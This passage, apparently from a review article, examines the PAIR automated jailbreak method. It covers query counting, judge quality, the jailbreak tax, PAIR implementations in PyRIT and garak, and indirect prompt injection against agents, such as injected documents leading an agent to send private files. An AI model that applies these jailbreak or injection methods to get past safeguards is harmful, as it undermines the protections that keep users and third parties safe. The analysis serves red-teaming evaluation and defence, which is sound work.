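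Chao and colleagues also ran PAIR's targets at temperature 0, which makes a model give essentially the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. Resending a request would have gained nothing, so PAIR's successes had to come from changes to the wording. But people normally use chatbots at higher temperatures, where answers vary and an attacker can repeat a request with almost no effort. A fair baseline for PAIR in those conditions would be 90 direct requests, or 90 randomly altered ones, as in the Best-of-N attack.

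### Queries per success

The "twenty queries" in the title of the PAIR paper is an average over successful attacks only. In the 2023 version, five of the seven targets had averages below 20. In the main results of the final paper, most of the targets on which PAIR succeeded at all had averages above 20.

Counting queries only for successful attacks can make a resistant model look easy to attack. In the 2023 results, PAIR succeeded on 31 of 50 behaviours with GPT-4 and only three with Claude 2, but its averages were similar, at 16.6 queries per success on GPT-4 and 17.7 on Claude 2. Each failure used all 60 queries. When those are included, PAIR used about 53 queries per success on GPT-4 and about 960 on Claude 2.

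JailbreakBench's average query counts appear to include failures. PAIR averaged 30 queries on GPT-3.5, 34 on Vicuna, 51 on GPT-4 and 88 on Llama 2, where it had no successes. The Llama 2 average is slightly below the maximum of 90, which suggests that PAIR's own judge ended a few runs early by accepting responses that the official judge later rejected.

Even by this stricter count, PAIR requires thousands of times fewer queries than GCG's 256,000. The correction matters more when comparing PAIR with similar methods, whose query counts differ by a factor of about two.

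### Whether the answers are useful

HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model tries to comply with a harmful request, even if the response is useless. An attack that gets a model to write faulty malicious code therefore succeeds, because the aim is to measure the model's safeguards separately from its skill. That is a reasonable standard for a developer who wants to know whether the safeguards held, but it is a poor measure of how much a jailbreak would help a criminal.

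Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) designed StrongREJECT, the evaluator in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, to measure how much help a response gives. It scores a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific the response is and one for how convincing. To compare it with other judges, they collected five people's ratings of each of 1,361 responses and took the median.

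The PAIR paper's judging instructions did poorly, overrating responses by 0.15 on average on the same scale. When Souly and colleagues ranked jailbreak methods by these scores, the ranking correlated at only 0.25 with the human one, compared with 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier and at least 0.85 for the two versions of StrongREJECT. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PAIR's judge, because it uses the whole range of scores, whereas Chao and colleagues count only a 10 as a jailbreak. Still, it suggests that high agreement on whether a jailbreak occurred does not make a judge good at ranking attacks by how useful the answers are.

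PAIR itself did much better than its judge. Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 forbidden requests and the StrongREJECT evaluator. Most of the jailbreaks produced poor answers, but PAIR and PAP were among the few they considered highly effective. This is some of the best evidence that PAIR's successes are not due only to lenient grading, because it comes from another team and a stricter test.

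The same study found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues sent the altered requests to Dolphin, which had no safety training and would answer them anyway. They also gave GPT-4o harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

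Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They trained models to refuse harmless subjects such as mathematics and biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were right. Accuracy fell consistently across five benchmarks. The largest drop, 92% in mathematics, is not necessarily typical of jailbreaks in general or of PAIR. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals in mathematics, and an ordinary attack success rate would have counted the wrong answers as successes.

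## PAIR in testing tools, company reports and policy documents

Software toolkits, company announcements and press coverage mention PAIR, but a mention does not always mean that anyone ran the attack. A group may have run existing PAIR code, written its own implementation, separately developed a similar loop of attacker and judge, or just cited the paper. A citation shows only that someone considered the paper relevant. Results are comparable with PAIR's published success rates only if they come from the original code or a faithful implementation, run with similar settings.

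Researchers often run existing PAIR code. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, for example, used HarmBench's version. The developers of PyRIT and garak, two widely used toolkits, instead built PAIR on top of TAP.

### Microsoft's PyRIT

PyRIT, short for Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is an open-source framework for red teaming generative AI systems. When it released PyRIT in February 2024, Microsoft (2024) acknowledged PAIR as earlier academic work on automating red teaming. At launch, the toolkit already had a loop much like PAIR's, in which an agent sent a prompt to the target, a scoring engine rated the answer, and the agent used the rating to write its next prompt. But PyRIT began as a set of scripts in 2022, a year before the PAIR paper, so the resemblance is not evidence that Microsoft took the idea from Chao and colleagues.

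In one exercise on a Copilot system, Microsoft generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. This supports automation in general but is little evidence about PAIR, which was not yet one of PyRIT's named attacks. Microsoft also presented PyRIT as a way to find areas for human experts to examine, not as a replacement for them.

PyRIT added its own implementation of PAIR in version 0.4.0, later in 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit*, a copy of the release notes, lists it as a new attack alongside TAP and Crescendo. The developers rebuilt PAIR as a special case of TAP in version 0.5.2, according to Microsoft's *Releases* page.

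The default settings are much smaller than those in the PAIR paper:

| Version | Streams | Prompts per stream | Query budget | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR paper, July 2024 | 30 | 3 | 90 | Llama Guard |
| PyRIT, 2025 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Model chosen by the user |
| PyRIT, June 2026 | 3 | 5 | 15 | Configurable |

The 2025 figures come from Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.orchestrator.multi_turn.pair_orchestrator*, and the 2026 figures come from its documentation page *pyrit executor attack*. Users can raise the 2026 limits, but the default settings run a far weaker test than the one Chao and colleagues reported.

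If each stream had an independent 10% chance of jailbreaking a target for a particular behaviour, at least one of three streams would succeed 27% of the time, and at least one of 30 would succeed 96% of the time. Real streams are not independent, because some behaviours are harder than others for every stream, so the true differences would be smaller. Still, a model that resists three prompts from PyRIT's PAIR might well be jailbroken by 90 prompts.

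The 2026 defaults also devote a smaller share of prompts to first drafts (three of 15, compared with 30 of 90 in the paper). PAIR tends to succeed early in a stream, so five streams of three would probably be a better use of the 15 prompts.

PyRIT's instructions to the attacker also differ from those of Chao and colleagues, who varied them between streams. PyRIT had a separate file of PAIR instructions in 2025, but by June 2026 its PAIR attack used TAP's instructions. Because PAIR's success depends partly on these instructions, PyRIT's results could differ from the published ones even with the same models and budget.

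The 2025 version also set the threshold for success at 0.8 out of 1. When Chao and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge, they counted only the top score as a jailbreak. A lower threshold can end the search at a partly compliant answer, which makes the attack look more successful and can stop it before it finds a more serious failure.

PyRIT implements PAIR's basic algorithm. The 2026 version always generates one successor per prompt and turns off TAP's check for off-topic prompts, so it keeps PAIR's known weakness of using queries on milder requests.

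### garak and Strands Agents

garak, NVIDIA's open-source vulnerability scanner, has tests called probes for PAIR and TAP. Its TAP module wraps an existing implementation from the company Robust Intelligence, and the PAIR probe runs the same software with different settings. The developers describe this probe as equivalent to PAIR, but its listed defaults include four branches per prompt and pruning, the two features that distinguish TAP from PAIR. The only difference between the listed defaults for the two probes is that PAIR has two streams and TAP has one. Unless the code overrides these values, a default run of garak's PAIR probe is really a TAP search. It belongs with implementations of the algorithm, but its results should not be compared with PAIR's without checking the settings.

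The default judge inside the loop is GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, even though garak's developers warn that this part of the attack needs a particularly good model. A separate detector evaluates the final result. Panfilov and colleagues found that a weak judge inside the loop does little harm if a better classifier grades every attempt, but matters more if the classifier grades only the attack's preferred prompt.

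Both live probes are inactive by default. They need an attacker and a judge as well as the target, which can require a lot of computing power. The version that is active by default sends stored prompts from earlier TAP runs. Like JailbreakBench's stored prompts, these take less computing power to use but do not adapt to the target's refusals. A routine garak scan may therefore include prompts from PAIR's successor without running an adaptive attack. The PAIR probe's default goal is a single weapons-related request, so its default result is not an attack success rate over a range of behaviours.

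Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools), has a newer implementation. By July 2026, its evaluation package included a "PAIR single-stream multi-turn attack strategy". Using a single stream removes PAIR's practice of starting several attempts in parallel, which seems to account for much of the method's strength. The label "multi-turn" may indicate another difference from the original, which sends the target each prompt separately.

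### Promptfoo's catalogue entry

The developers of promptfoo, another open-source testing tool, publish a catalogue of language-model vulnerabilities. Its entry for PAIR, *Automated LLM Jailbreak*, summarises the paper and recommends regular red teaming with techniques like PAIR. The entry is not evidence that promptfoo's own software runs PAIR.

The entry also shows how details can get lost when a research result becomes a security notice. It lists nine models as evaluated in the paper, but only seven were targets in the main results. The other two were Mixtral, which wrote the prompts, and Llama Guard, which judged the answers. The entry's "affected systems" include Mixtral and Claude 2.1, although PAIR had no successes on Claude 2.1 in the final paper. The entry would therefore mislead a company using it to decide which models are vulnerable.

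Promptfoo notes that PAIR's findings are "paper-reported" and that independent reproduction is not documented. That caution is reasonable for a catalogue that summarises individual papers, but the HarmBench and StrongREJECT teams both tested PAIR independently in 2024. Their success rates differed, but both found that it could jailbreak several well-known models.

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists promptfoo as now part of OpenAI, but this is not evidence that OpenAI uses PAIR to test its own models. The same comparison lists about 27,000 GitHub stars for promptfoo in November 2026, compared with 10,000 for garak and 4,800 for PyRIT. Stars are a rough measure of interest, but they do not show how many people use a tool or have selected a PAIR attack.

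### What companies have reported

Microsoft is the clearest example of a company adopting PAIR, because it built and maintains an implementation in its PyRIT toolkit. This is different from publishing results, since a toolkit can include dozens of attacks and its documentation does not show which ones the company ran before releasing a product. In April 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced an AI Red Teaming Agent for Azure cloud customers, which uses PyRIT's built-in strategies to scan models and applications and reports attack success rates. PyRIT included PAIR by then, but the description of these scans mentions the strategies only in general, so it is safer to class the product as a user of PyRIT than of PAIR.

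Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a similar loop. The attacker had to get past a monitor as well as the target model, so the success rates measure their combined protection. A low rate would not show that the model alone could resist PAIR.

Researchers at the bank Capital One cited PAIR in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey for organisations that want to build their own red-teaming systems. The survey groups PAIR with other methods that share its loop of attack, evaluation and revision. That loop may be PAIR's most lasting contribution to company practice, but it is the hardest to measure, since PyRIT shows that engineers could arrive at much the same design independently.

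Early press coverage promoted PAIR as a product-testing method. VentureBeat told companies that they could use it to find and patch vulnerabilities cheaply, and reported an average running time of about five minutes, compared with 150 minutes for earlier automated attacks. PAIR only finds safety loopholes, although the article opened by claiming that it could "automatically stop" them. Fixing them takes further training or additional safeguards, and HarmBench's results with R2D2 suggest that training a model against one attack may leave it vulnerable to others.

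VentureBeat also reported that PAIR had been unable to jailbreak the Claude models. The 2023 results reprinted in the final paper include three successes in 50 attempts on Claude 2, so it would have been more accurate to say that PAIR rarely succeeded. The difference matters to developers because even a small success rate gives them examples to study.

### Security guidance and the move to agents

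Recent security guidance covers much more than whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request. In October 2026, the security nonprofit OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which applies to models, applications, multimodal interfaces and agents. Its method has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. OWASP's summary does not mention individual attacks, so it does not endorse PAIR. An automated jailbreak search would be useful mainly in the exploitation phase, and a team would still have to work out what an attacker could achieve with a successful prompt and how to fix the weakness.

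PAIR's original design fits a simple chatbot, where the attack arrives in the user's message and any harm appears in the answer. An agent may instead encounter malicious instructions in material it reads while doing a legitimate task, such as a web page or document, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. The harm may also be an action, such as sending a private file to a stranger, and the agent's written answer could still look innocent.

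A test of this kind would keep some of PAIR's structure. The attacker could write a document instead of a user's message, and revise it after each failure. But the judge would need a record of the agent's actions, and the test would need a realistic set of tools and permissions. Without them, the test could show that a model would try to send the file, but not whether the surrounding system would have allowed it.

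The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*, published in June 2026, says that the toolkit "does not natively model agent state, authorization, or tool execution". PyRIT can simulate an agent's memory, roles and permissions through prompts, but it does not enforce them as a real system would. This limitation also applies to PyRIT's PAIR attack, which has limitations of its own. Running the attack against an agent's chat interface can still reveal a weakness in the underlying model, but a low success rate would not mean that the agent was safe.

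The comparison by Agent Security Index suggests five things to check in a tool for testing agents. It should be able to attack the real application, cover indirect prompt injection, hold conversations of several turns, relate its findings to a recognised security framework, and run on every new release. PAIR's attack loop does not by itself provide the middle three, but a toolkit can supply them separately. For example, Microsoft added support for indirect injection to PyRIT in version 0.2.0, three releases before it added PAIR.

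Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* guide for PyRIT classes TAP as a multi-turn attack. According to the guide, such attacks "tend to elicit harm more reliably than single-turn ones" because they exploit the conversation's history, though they need more requests. *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, by the Capital One researchers, instead distinguishes PAIR and TAP from attacks that build up a conversation with the target. Readers of a test report that describes PAIR only as "multi-turn" could therefore think the test covered gradual manipulation over a long conversation, when every prompt had actually started a new one.

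The same researchers point to RedAgent, a later method that adapts its attacks to the particular agent and its surroundings. PAIR's attacker adapts only to the target's replies, which may partly explain why it did poorly against systems of cooperating models in the study by Jia and colleagues.
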